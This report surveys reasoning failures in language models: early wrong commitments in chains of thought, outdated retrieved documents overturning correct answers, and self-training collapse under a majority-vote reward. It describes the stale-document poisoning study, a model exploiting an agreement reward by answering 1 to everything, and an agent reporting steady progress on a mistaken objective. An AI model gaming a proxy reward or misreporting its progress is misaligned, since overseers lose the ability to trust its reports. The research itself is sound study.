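# Reasoning Failures in AI Systems: Local Optima, Outdated Reasoning and Decline During Self-Improvement

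## What the three kinds of failure are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. The leading models now write long intermediate steps before they answer, and developers connect them to search engines, code editors and stores of notes so that they can work on a single task for hours. Among other failures, such a system may settle on a mistaken line of reasoning and stay with it, rely on a fact that has since changed, or lose abilities while it trains on or rewrites its own work.

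### One case of each

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, describe a geometry problem that a model got wrong because of one early step. In the twelfth segment of its written reasoning (a segment is roughly a paragraph), the model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle, and its later steps were consistent with that assumption. When the researchers deleted that segment and everything after it, then let the model continue, it worked out the irregular figure and reached the correct answer. This is an example of a wrong commitment, an early false assumption or unjustified step that restricts all the reasoning after it. Chen and colleagues found wrong commitments in 89% of the failures they examined. Those failures came from four open models, the largest of which, GPT-OSS-120B, is well behind the strongest models of 2026.

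The second failure comes from stale information, which was once right but has been superseded by newer knowledge, and it can occur without any mistake in reasoning. For example, medical guidelines once recommended beta-blockers, which slow the heart, as routine treatment after a heart attack, even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally. They have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice, but an assistant that looks up documents before it answers can easily find the old guideline. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 such reversals from medicine, law, software and platform policy. Without any documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the current answer to 83 of the medical questions. When given one outdated document, which drew on genuine official sources, it no longer gave the current answer to 74 of those 83. The version of GPT-5.5 tested dates from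 April 2026, so the evidence covers a recent commercial model but not the strongest ones released since.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of decline during self-improvement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on about 17,000 competition problems without giving it the answers. They rewarded it when a solution matched the most common answer among its own 32 attempts. Its accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then fell. By step 1,200 it answered 1 to everything. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it printed the word "espionage" and then a 1. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on these problems, but the experiment did not include any frontier models.

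### A local optimum in numbers

"Getting stuck" has a precise meaning in optimisation, the search for the highest value of some quantity. A simple example is a row of ten positions, each with a height.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

A hill-climbing program starts at position 0 and repeatedly moves to the higher of the neighbouring positions, stopping when neither is higher than its current one. It climbs from height 1 to 3 to 5 and stops at position 2, where the neighbours have heights 3 and 4. The summit, at height 9, is at position 8, but running the program longer under the same rule would not move it from position 2. Position 2 is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists further away.

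Whether position 2 is a local optimum depends on the moves the rule allows. A jump of four places from there lands at height 4, which is lower than 5, so the program would reject it. A jump of five lands at height 7, and the program can climb from there to the summit as usual. It would also reach the summit if it started anywhere from position 5 onward, or if it could temporarily accept lower heights to cross the valley.

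The picture fits the geometry case fairly well. Small repairs to a solution that relies on the circle leave the circle in place, and to remove it the model must give up a lot of consistent work before anything improves. The picture fits the outdated guideline less well, because the old answer was the best one when it was assessed, and the best answer has since changed.

The term "local optimum" is useful for some of these failures but misleading for others, and it fits the self-trained model worst of all. The reward in that experiment depended only on agreement, and a model that answers 1 to everything agrees with itself perfectly. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every prompt is an optimal policy under their reward. The search therefore found the global maximum of the wrong quantity.

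### Tokens, context and entropy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. From the prompt and the tokens so far, the weights yield a probability for every possible next token; the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In symbols,

y<sup>k+1</sup> ~ π<sub>θ</sub>( · | x, y<sup>≤k</sup>),

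where x is the prompt, y<sup>≤k</sup> the first k tokens of the response and θ the weights. This drawing is called sampling, and because of it two runs on the same prompt can differ. A setting known as temperature flattens the probabilities before the draw, which produces more varied text, or sharpens them.

Everything to the right of the bar is the model's context: the prompt, any documents added by a search, and the model's own earlier output. A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps it produces before its answer. The formula conditions on the trace in the same way as on the question, so a false statement in the trace's twelfth paragraph becomes part of the input for the thirteenth.

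Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is usually calculated in bits, as H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p. Two tokens at 50% each give 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08 bits. At low entropy, repeated sampling returns nearly the same text each time. This is useful if the text is right, but if it is wrong, sampling again is unlikely to produce an alternative.

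### Many attempts, and something to check them

A single attempt is a poor measure of what a model can do. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)<sup>k</sup>, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)<sup>k</sup>.

For p = 0.05, this gives 5% at one attempt, 64% at twenty and over 99% at a hundred. For p = 0, it stays at zero however many attempts the model makes. The share of problems that a model can solve at all when allowed many attempts is its coverage, which can differ greatly between models with similar scores at one attempt. For example, one model might always solve half the problems in a test and never the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both score 50% on pass@1, but at a hundred attempts the first still scores 50% and the second almost 100%.

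A right answer among a hundred is of little use until something picks it out. A verifier is anything that checks an output, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of indefinite integrals, where a closed-form solution can be hard to find but can be tested by evaluating it numerically at a few sample points.

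Without a verifier, a system can take a majority vote among its own attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of votes grows. With p = 0.6 and 101 votes, that chance is about 98%. But if p = 0.4 and the wrong attempts all make the same mistake, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, even though at least one of the 101 attempts is almost certainly right. A single attempt would be right 40% of the time.

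Training can also rely on verifiers. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earned a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an output earns the reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running a program. Shafayat and colleagues replaced this check with the majority vote, so the reward contained no information about the right answers beyond what the model could already produce.

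### Where a system gets stuck

An error in a reasoning trace lasts as long as the text that contains it. Anyone who can edit the trace can remove the error, as Chen and colleagues did with the circle, but finding the right place to cut is difficult. A new conversation starts without the error.

An error in the trained weights persists across conversations. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a very small open model, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 passes, rewarding confidence (low entropy over the whole response) but not correctness. On 22 of the 25, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The experiment is too small for the proportion to be a forecast for larger models, but it shows how training can entrench a model's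 initial preference without testing whether it is correct. Undoing that requires training the model again or going back to an earlier copy.

Frame lock-in means continuing to do well on a question or measure that is no longer the right one. It occurs in the plan of a long project, which only agents have. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as a search or an edit to a file, receives the result and chooses again, usually with a memory of notes and files that outlasts any one context. Suppose an agent has a week to improve a rainfall forecast. On the first day it decides that the problem is in the temperature data, and it spends the next five days cleaning them. It can do this without making an error in any single step. Its decision is recorded in the task list, scripts and notes, so a fresh copy of the model with an empty context will read the notes and continue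 the same work. The agent may even report steady progress, because the temperature error falls every day.

Stale information can be in any of these places. The outdated guideline was in the context. The weights can also contain stale information, because a model's training data stop at some date. Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, without any documents, correctly answered all the questions about long-settled medical reversals but only 87% of those about recent ones, although the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. A note that an agent wrote in March can also be false by June.

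### Forms of self-improvement

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly improves its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. It divides the process into stages in which the system acquires data, selects some of it, trains on the selection and refines its answers as it produces them. An automatic evaluation guides the whole process. The stages affect one another, so a fault in the evaluation can affect which data are selected and, through training, the model's weights.

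In the simplest form of self-improvement, a model trains on its own outputs. In STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), a well-known method, a model writes reasoning for a set of problems and is then trained on the reasoning that leads to correct answers. When the model can't solve a problem, it is given the answer and writes plausible reasoning that leads to it, which is also used for training. Other forms leave the model's weights unchanged. An agent can rewrite its memory or its skills (stored procedures for tasks it has seen before), or edit the code of the program around the model. In the most ambitious form, the system does AI research, proposing and running the experiments that shape its successor.

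These processes differ in how much information they get from outside. Yang and colleagues call any cycle that runs automatically "closed-loop", even if it includes a separate verifier or a teacher model. In a stricter sense, a closed loop is a self-improvement process that gets no information from outside the system being improved. An outside signal is information the system did not generate itself, such as new data, test results or human judgement. STaR has an outside signal because somebody supplied the correct answers, whereas the majority-vote training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B used only the problems.

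### Neither ignorance nor a slip

A model that lacks a fact or method fails at every attempt, and more sampling neither helps nor harms. A random slip, such as a dropped minus sign, will probably not recur in the next attempt, and a majority vote cancels it. Researchers have had to design their measurements to separate the failures discussed here from ignorance and random slips. Ahmed and colleagues count an answer as overturned only if the same model got it right without the document, which rules out ignorance. Chen and colleagues exclude minor arithmetic errors from their definition of a wrong commitment. They measure how severe a failure is by the escape probability, the share of fresh continuations from a given point in a failed trace that reach the correct answer.

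This kind of failure is not always easy to tell apart from ignorance, though. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 17.5% of the time when it continued from before the suspected error, and 6.7% of the time when it continued from a later point, where it was already checking or reconsidering its work. The gap suggests that the early step does damage, but more than four in five attempts failed even with that step removed. Some of the reasoning was surely cut in the wrong place, since an imperfect diagnostic model chose where to cut. In other cases the problem may have been too hard for the model.

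In all three kinds of failure, more effort of the same kind does not correct the error and can make it worse. Once the false step is in the context, further reasoning achieves little, as the 6.7% shows. Following outdated documents more closely does harm. An explicit instruction to follow the document raised the share of overturned medical answers from 30% to 66% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 37% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B, both small open models. The self-trained model lost its gains through further training on the same reward, which kept rising as accuracy fell and so gave no sign of when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers for 1% of the problems, held back from training, were enough to locate the peak in accuracy.

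## Three explanations of why the failures happen

Researchers disagree about why these failures happen, and therefore about how to fix them. The built-in explanation is that any system that writes one token after another, and then learns from its own writing, will produce them. The engineering explanation is that they come from the objectives, data and sampling methods that developers currently use, and that better choices will remove them. The missing-observer explanation is that a system that improves itself against some measure has no independent way to judge whether that measure is still the right one. Few researchers rely on one explanation alone, and some of the best arguments for one explanation come from papers that favour another.

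### Errors that compound

In May 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a LinkedIn post that autoregressive language models are "exponentially diverging and doomed". A model is autoregressive if it generates each token from the tokens before it, as nearly all current language models do. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) restate his argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay* before disputing it. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is (1−e)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being entirely right, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance.

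The same reasoning gives a horizon, the longest task that a system can complete at a required success rate. Write p for the accuracy of one step and s for the required success rate. The horizon H is the number of steps at which

p<sup>H</sup> = s.

Taking logarithms gives H ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
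| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

This table gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the horizon ten times longer. But the horizon is about 69 times shorter for a user who needs the system to succeed 99% of the time rather than 50%.

Strictly, p<sup>n</sup> is the chance of a run with no errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) applies it to outputs such as a bill of materials but warns that it is only a guide to intuition, because one misread constraint tends to spoil everything that depends on it. The paper suggests that this clustering of errors can push the true probability below p<sup>n</sup>. But if average accuracy is held fixed, clustering raises the probability. If a hundred steps with p = 0.99 all succeed or fail together, 99% of runs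 have no errors, compared with 37% if the steps are independent. LeCun's pessimism also depends on the claim that a single error is enough to ruin the result.

There are two reasons to believe this claim. The first is that the model can only add text. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes this as the main structural weakness of such systems, because the model cannot itself undo an early error. It can write that an earlier step was wrong, but the wrong step stays in its context. The second reason is that training differs from use. In training, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote or checked, whereas in use it predicts from its own output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the established term "exposure bias" for the result: after one error, the model draws every later token from probabilities conditioned on text that contains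 the error.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) puts this second reason into a short recurrence. Let q<sub>t</sub> be the chance of failure at step t, q the chance when everything before it was right, and c the strength with which earlier errors raise later ones. Then

q<sub>t</sub> ≈ q + c (q<sub>1</sub> + … + q<sub>t−1</sub>).

Subtracting each step from the next gives q<sub>t+1</sub> − q<sub>t</sub> ≈ c q<sub>t</sub>, so the failure rate grows like compound interest, with q<sub>t</sub> ≈ q(1+c)<sup>t−1</sup>. For example, if q = 1% and c = 0.05, the fiftieth step fails about 11% of the time, compared with 1% if c = 0. These values are only illustrative, since the paper doesn't fit q or c to data and presents the recurrence as a qualitative approximation. Researchers call the tendency of earlier failures to make later ones more likely self-conditioning,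 and experiments are needed to tell whether c is above zero in real models.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model may keep producing wrong output once its context contains some. It found that two language models often got the last digit of a product wrong when they wrote out the whole product, but became more accurate and more confident when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. Ordinary compounding of errors doesn't explain this, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, which also makes it easier to find than the middle digits.

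### The case for architectural causes

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), classes a failure as fundamental when it is intrinsic to how models are built and so appears across many kinds of task. Several of its examples match the failures in this report. Models suffer far more than people from proactive interference, in which older information disrupts the recall of newer information. They often keep to learned patterns after the context has changed, and they give too much weight to whatever comes first. When they plan for robots, they work step by step without a mechanism for detecting and correcting earlier mistakes.

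The survey links some of these failures to the transformer, the design behind most language models. The usual version processes each token using only the tokens to its left. This restriction, called causal masking, makes models sensitive to order regardless of their training data. The clearest case is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Researchers found it in GPT-style models but not in BERT, an older model that uses context from both directions.

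As Song and colleagues use the word, however, "fundamental" covers faults in training as well as in design, and it does not mean incurable. The remedies they list for the reversal curse add reversed versions of the facts to the training data and leave the architecture unchanged. They attribute biases such as undue weight on early information to the training text and the human raters used in later training, as well as to masking. They also report that feedback and explicit error handling significantly reduce planning errors.

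*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes the failures as "intrinsic theoretical barriers". One of its proofs lists all the models in some computable collection and all possible inputs, then defines the true answer to input number i as something other than model number i's output. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. The argument is valid, but it applies to any computer program, including one that revises its work perfectly well. It also chooses the true answers so that each model gets one wrong, so it doesn't show how often models will fail on questions people ask.

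They attribute reasoning failures to training that rewards likely continuations rather than valid inferences. But that is a property of the training objective, which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already replaces. Their evidence on reasoning therefore supports the engineering explanation at least as much as their own.

The built-in explanation also applies to self-training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports Zenil's theoretical argument that if the share of information from outside shrinks towards zero, a self-training system must degenerate, so that its outputs lose variety and its errors grow.

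If the failures are built in, better models should handle longer tasks, but their accuracy should still fall towards zero as task length increases. More reasoning after a wrong step should seldom help. Self-training without an outside signal should eventually stop working, whatever method the developers use.

### Apple's puzzle experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the first of these predictions. The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup>−1 moves. The other puzzles required the models to swap rows of checkers, restack blocks and ferry pairs of people across a river under restrictions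 on who may be together.

A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see where a solution first went wrong. They ran 25 samples per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with its ordinary counterpart, V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1.

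On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models' traces grew longer with puzzle size, but began to shorten near the point of collapse, although most of the models had plenty of tokens left. Trace length dropped most steeply in o3-mini.

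The traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles, it often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On hard puzzles, it often fixed on an early wrong solution and used the rest of its token budget on it, as the model in the geometry problem did with its circle. In another test on two of the puzzles, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt so that the models only had to carry it out, but their accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size.

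The horizon formula explains part of this. Models began to fail at eight disks, which take 255 moves. A model needs about 99.7% accuracy per move to complete half of its eight-disk runs without an error, and about 99.93% for ten disks. If the problem is execution, supplying the algorithm would not help, because a model that knows the plan can still make mistakes carrying it out.

Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed a river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11, and its moves were valid only up to about the fourth. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made an error before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 without one with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them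 in training. If so, the training data would be the cause of the early failures rather than the length of the solution.

Another objection concerns the design, parts of which Lawsen (2025) thought might have made the models' reported accuracy unfairly low, as Song and colleagues note. If writing down a move takes ten tokens, a solution for thirteen disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit before any reasoning. The river puzzle used a three-person boat for more than three pairs, and it can't be solved with that boat for six or more pairs. Failures on puzzles of those sizes are not evidence about the models' reasoning. But these objections don't apply to the failures at eight disks or at three pairs.

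Another objection is that writing out hundreds of moves one by one is a strange way to use a computer. A model that can run code could write a short program that generates the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues themselves describe their puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning.

The models in the experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the problem sizes at which they collapsed can't be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026. If newer models collapsed only at larger sizes, that would not settle the dispute, because both the built-in and the engineering explanation predict improvement. It would be more informative to measure the shape of the decline and to test whether models still write less as they approach the limit.

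### Choices that can be changed

The standard reply to LeCun is that models correct errors. If a model repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, its effective accuracy per step in the horizon formula rises from p to 1 − (1−p)(1−r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, effective accuracy is 0.999, the same as if the model made a tenth as many errors, and the horizon at 50% success rises from 69 steps to 693.

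Arbuzov and colleagues add that errors are not evenly spread. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They call these "key tokens" and expect the error rate on all the others to approach zero as context builds up. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct output becomes

P ≈ (1−e<sub>key</sub>)<sup>k</sup> (1−e<sub>non</sub>)<sup>n−k</sup>.

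If an answer of 1,000 tokens has only ten key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are safe, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

But the result depends heavily on k. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, the same answer contains 90 key tokens and is right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy then still declines exponentially with length, but more slowly. It avoids exponential decline only if k grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, as Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

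The stronger evidence from Arbuzov and colleagues is that majority voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. Voting can help that much only if different attempts make different errors. But they also expect that after an error on a key token, the later tokens will "cohere with the wrong commitment". Their reply to LeCun therefore deals well with scattered errors but leaves wrong commitments largely unaddressed. GPT-OSS-20B rarely recovered after a suspected error, which suggests that r may be low for wrong commitments.

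Chen, Wang and Qu describe a group of researchers who treat collapse in self-training as an engineering problem. According to one paper they cite, self-play, in which a model sets its own problems, avoids collapse when developers separately control which data enter training and what ties the reward to reality. According to another, collapse in self-training on reasoning comes from unbalanced data and overlong reasoning, both of which can be fixed. On this view, the model that learned to answer 1 to every question shows only that agreement with itself was a bad reward.

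But a good reward may not be enough. Chen, Wang and Qu also report work by Lin on training models to write code, where the reward came from actually checking the output. Accuracy on a single attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and penalties meant to keep the model close to its earlier state did not prevent the collapse. Supporters of the engineering explanation can reasonably answer that the optimisation method is also a choice. But their explanation is hard to refute if they can always point to one more choice, so it matters what would count as a fix.

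A proposed fix should first beat a baseline that uses the same amount of computation. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a comparison of 34 ways of using extra computation to produce answers, in which the best gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about 20 times as much computation. They also cite an experiment by Cupiał and colleagues that separates the effect of feedback from the effects of trying again, correcting the format or using more computation. Without such controls, a method that only gives a model more attempts can appear to teach it self-correction.

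The fix should also raise the escape probability after a wrong commitment, since removing random slips would improve average accuracy without helping a model recover from one. It should change how performance declines as tasks grow, because the built-in explanation also predicts a longer horizon on the same curve. In self-training, the gain must last. The experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have looked like a success if it had ended when accuracy peaked. The fix's developers should state what information came from outside the model, so that nobody attributes gains from human labels or a test suite to the model's own judgement.

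### The missing observer

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) states the premises of the missing-observer explanation most clearly, although its conclusion is optimistic. Schaul imagines an agent learning inside a closed system. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance, but that judgement cannot reach the agent, so it must learn from substitutes inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic.

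In such a system, Schaul argues, an agent can master any desired ability if three conditions hold:

- The feedback must carry enough information, and it must agree with what the observer wants and keep agreeing throughout.
- The agent's experience must cover everything the observer cares about.
- The agent must have enough capacity and computing resources.

Each condition can fail on its own. The hill-climbing program measured height perfectly but failed on coverage because it never checked the higher ground. The model that answered 1 to everything failed on feedback.

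Schaul explains why reinforcement learning can't repair such a reward: "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". He finds that none of the usual ways of training language models provides good enough feedback for a closed system. Next-token prediction is well grounded in real text but poorly matched to what users want. Human preferences match what users want by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A learned model of those preferences closes the system again, but the agent can learn to exploit that model.

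Schaul's example of a system that might work is an agent that proves mathematical statements. A proof checker verifies the proofs, and the agent earns a point for each new proof from a fixed collection. The observer cares only whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and the agent might eventually build up enough useful intermediate results to do so. Schaul concludes that closed improvement is possible in principle. He proposes many narrow "language games", each with its own reliable score, and a critic that judges which games are worth playing. His paper argues a position without reporting experiments, and it does not explain how the critic would detect that its own standards had gone wrong.

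Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish four ways a self-improvement loop can fail. In a self-confirming loop, the same model produces and judges the work, so the same errors affect both. If the reward depends on confidence, training reinforces the errors about which the model is most certain. In collapse, a model trained repeatedly on its own output first loses rare cases, and then the quality of its output declines. In diversity collapse, a model that sets problems for another converges on a small range that earns rewards, and the solver runs out of new things to learn.

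The fourth failure is frame lock-in, as in the agent that cleaned temperature data when its task was to forecast rain. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that such a loop can have honest feedback, varied outputs and stable training even though its objective "has ceased to be the one worth optimizing". They argue that the other three failures show up in quantities the loop already tracks, as a reward tied to confidence, a shrinking range of outputs or a narrowing set of tasks. Frame lock-in doesn't, because none of those quantities measures whether the objective is still worth optimizing.

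This line between the fourth failure and the rest is probably too sharp. In the experiment where He and colleagues rewarded confidence, someone who watched only the confidence reward could not have told a self-confirming loop from healthy learning, and the same was true of the majority-vote reward. Checking the variety of the model's answers would have exposed the drift towards 1, but somebody had to think of doing so. Frame lock-in may be the extreme case of the same difficulty.

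The evidence for frame lock-in is also thin, as Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge. They draw it from studies of other questions. In one, agents rediscovering laws in simulated physics reached the right answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. In another, records of earlier failures sped up some research tasks but could also confine a capable agent to the previous run's approach. A third examined how conversations between models drift towards the same few patterns, and they also cite it as evidence for diversity collapse. Each case is compatible with frame lock-in, but none tests whether a system can recognise that its objective is out of date.

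One encouraging case is A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks. It found that its internal development score was reaching record highs while performance on an external measure did not change. It then began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate, which it could do only because it had the external measure for comparison. It replaced a misleading indicator of its objective but kept the objective itself, which people had chosen.

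The missing-observer explanation therefore predicts that a little outside information will help more than a lot of further effort inside the loop. The Mirror Loop experiment, which Chen, Wang and Qu also describe, gives this some support. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round raised it again. How much outside information a system needs is unknown. If a small, fixed amount is enough, the result also fits the engineering explanation, since developers can choose to supply it.

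For frame lock-in, the outside information would have to be about the objective itself, which a proof checker or test suite does not supply. Chen, Wang and Qu propose a benchmark of deliberately outdated objectives that would score systems on whether they recognise the problem, not on how well they optimise. They say that no such benchmark exists, though developers could build one today.

### Where the explanations part

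The three explanations give different answers to the following questions, most of which experiments can address.

- Can a model abandon a wrong line of reasoning? If the failures are built in, it should seldom recover while the false step is in its context. If they come from training, better training should make recovery common.
- Do past errors breed new ones, and do larger or better-trained models overcome this? The built-in explanation needs the effect to persist at scale.
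- Why do outdated facts survive newer evidence? Interference from earlier text would favour the built-in explanation, while a cure through better data or document selection would favour the engineering one. On the missing-observer explanation, a system can't know that a fact has expired until something outside tells it.
- Does reinforcement learning add solutions that a model could not find before, or only make its existing ones more frequent? If it only does the latter, a better reward will not be enough to free a model from its starting point.
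- Must training on one's own output end in decline, and how much outside information prevents it? A small, constant amount would suit the engineering explanation. The built-in explanation would gain if decline returned despite a steady supply.
- Do agents that rewrite their memory or code keep their gains? Lasting gains with only internal checks would count against the missing-observer explanation.
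- Why do research agents stay with failing approaches? They may lack the skill to judge the evidence, which training could supply, or they may judge it well by a standard that has gone out of date.
- Which failures can a system detect from its own measurements? Chen, Wang and Qu say all but frame lock-in, while the experiments with confidence and agreement as rewards suggest that the list of exceptions is longer.

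## Whether a model can abandon a wrong line of reasoning

Language models sometimes abandon a false assumption in the middle of an answer. How often they do so is harder to establish, because many experiments start from collections of failed attempts, which leave out most of the attempts in which a model recovered.

### How a false assumption takes over

Suppose a problem gives a distance of 90 miles and a speed of 60 kilometres per hour, and asks for the travel time. Early in its reasoning trace, a model writes that both figures are in kilometres, and that sentence stays in the context for every later step. The model divides 90 by 60 and gets 1.5 hours, when the right answer is about 2.4 hours. It then checks its answer by multiplying 1.5 by 60, gets 90, and wrongly confirms it.

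The model did the check correctly, but the check could not have exposed the mistake, because the multiplication gives 90 whatever the units are. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | assumption true) / P(pass | assumption false).

Here both probabilities are 1, so the odds that the assumption is true don't change. For a check to be useful, the model would have to reread the units in the question, because a check that starts from the model's own working tests only whether the answer is consistent with the assumption.

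Researchers can study whether a model abandons wrong reasoning by planting an error and letting the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that continuations ending in a wrong answer reused more of the planted wording than continuations that bypassed the error without mentioning it. The wrong answers therefore came from the planted content.

In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, wrong beginnings to two kinds of grid puzzle. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands, and in Undead, the player places monsters so that the number visible along each line of sight, including through mirrors, matches the clues. For 300 puzzles of each kind, the researchers first gave the model about the first 15% of a correct solution, then replaced that opening with a branch that was wrong from the first move but did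 not yet break any obvious rule. Accuracy fell by 20.8 points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead (the paper's introduction gives about 11 for both). The correct opening had left accuracy close to its usual level, so the drop probably came more from the wrong branch than from the loss of the correct opening.

Even so, DeepSeek V3.2 normally solves 74% of the Bridges puzzles, so if its accuracy with the correct opening was about the same, it still solved roughly half of those that began with a wrong branch.

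The same experiment tested whether inconsistent errors are easier to catch. When the researchers altered a cell in the grid so that it contradicted the list of moves, accuracy on Bridges fell by 7.8 points, a borderline result. When they planted a rule violation in both, it fell by 10.6 points. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model can repair a contradiction by comparing the grid with the list, but can find a consistent violation only by checking the rules. The travel-time example fits this explanation, but the results on Undead don't support it, because the inconsistent error lowered accuracy there by 11.7 points and the consistent one by 11.3.

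### Measuring thinking traps

Chen and colleagues, who described the geometry problem with the false circle, use the term "thinking trap" for a wrong commitment that later doubts, new approaches and checks fail to undo. They collected 6,000 traces from their four open models on 1,500 competition problems. The judge, another language model called GLM-4.7, received the problem, the trace and the correct answer, and marked the earliest segment that contained a wrong commitment. That segment's number is the trap index.

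The judge also marked later self-checks, which were segments where the model questioned the assumption, proposed another method or ran a check but failed to fix the root error. Routine calculation did not count. To estimate the escape probability, the researchers cut each trace at these self-checks, added random later points where there were too few, and sampled 36 continuations per trace.

Across 484 failures, the overall trap rate was 89%, ranging from 80% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Of the traps, 44.4% began in the first fifth of the trace. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues cut failed traces at different points and measured how often the continuations succeeded.

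| Model | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later self-check | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the commitment helped all three models. When it was kept, the two smaller models succeeded about a third less often, and GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 62% less often. Size may not explain that difference, since the models come from different developers and each continued its own failures. Continuations from the self-checks succeeded more often than continuations from random points, so the self-checks were of some use.

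In part of the data, models escaped around 16–20% of traps in the first fifth of a trace, compared with 10–11% of those in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues explain that an early mistake leaves the model more room to reconsider before it answers.

### Why the 89% overstates the problem

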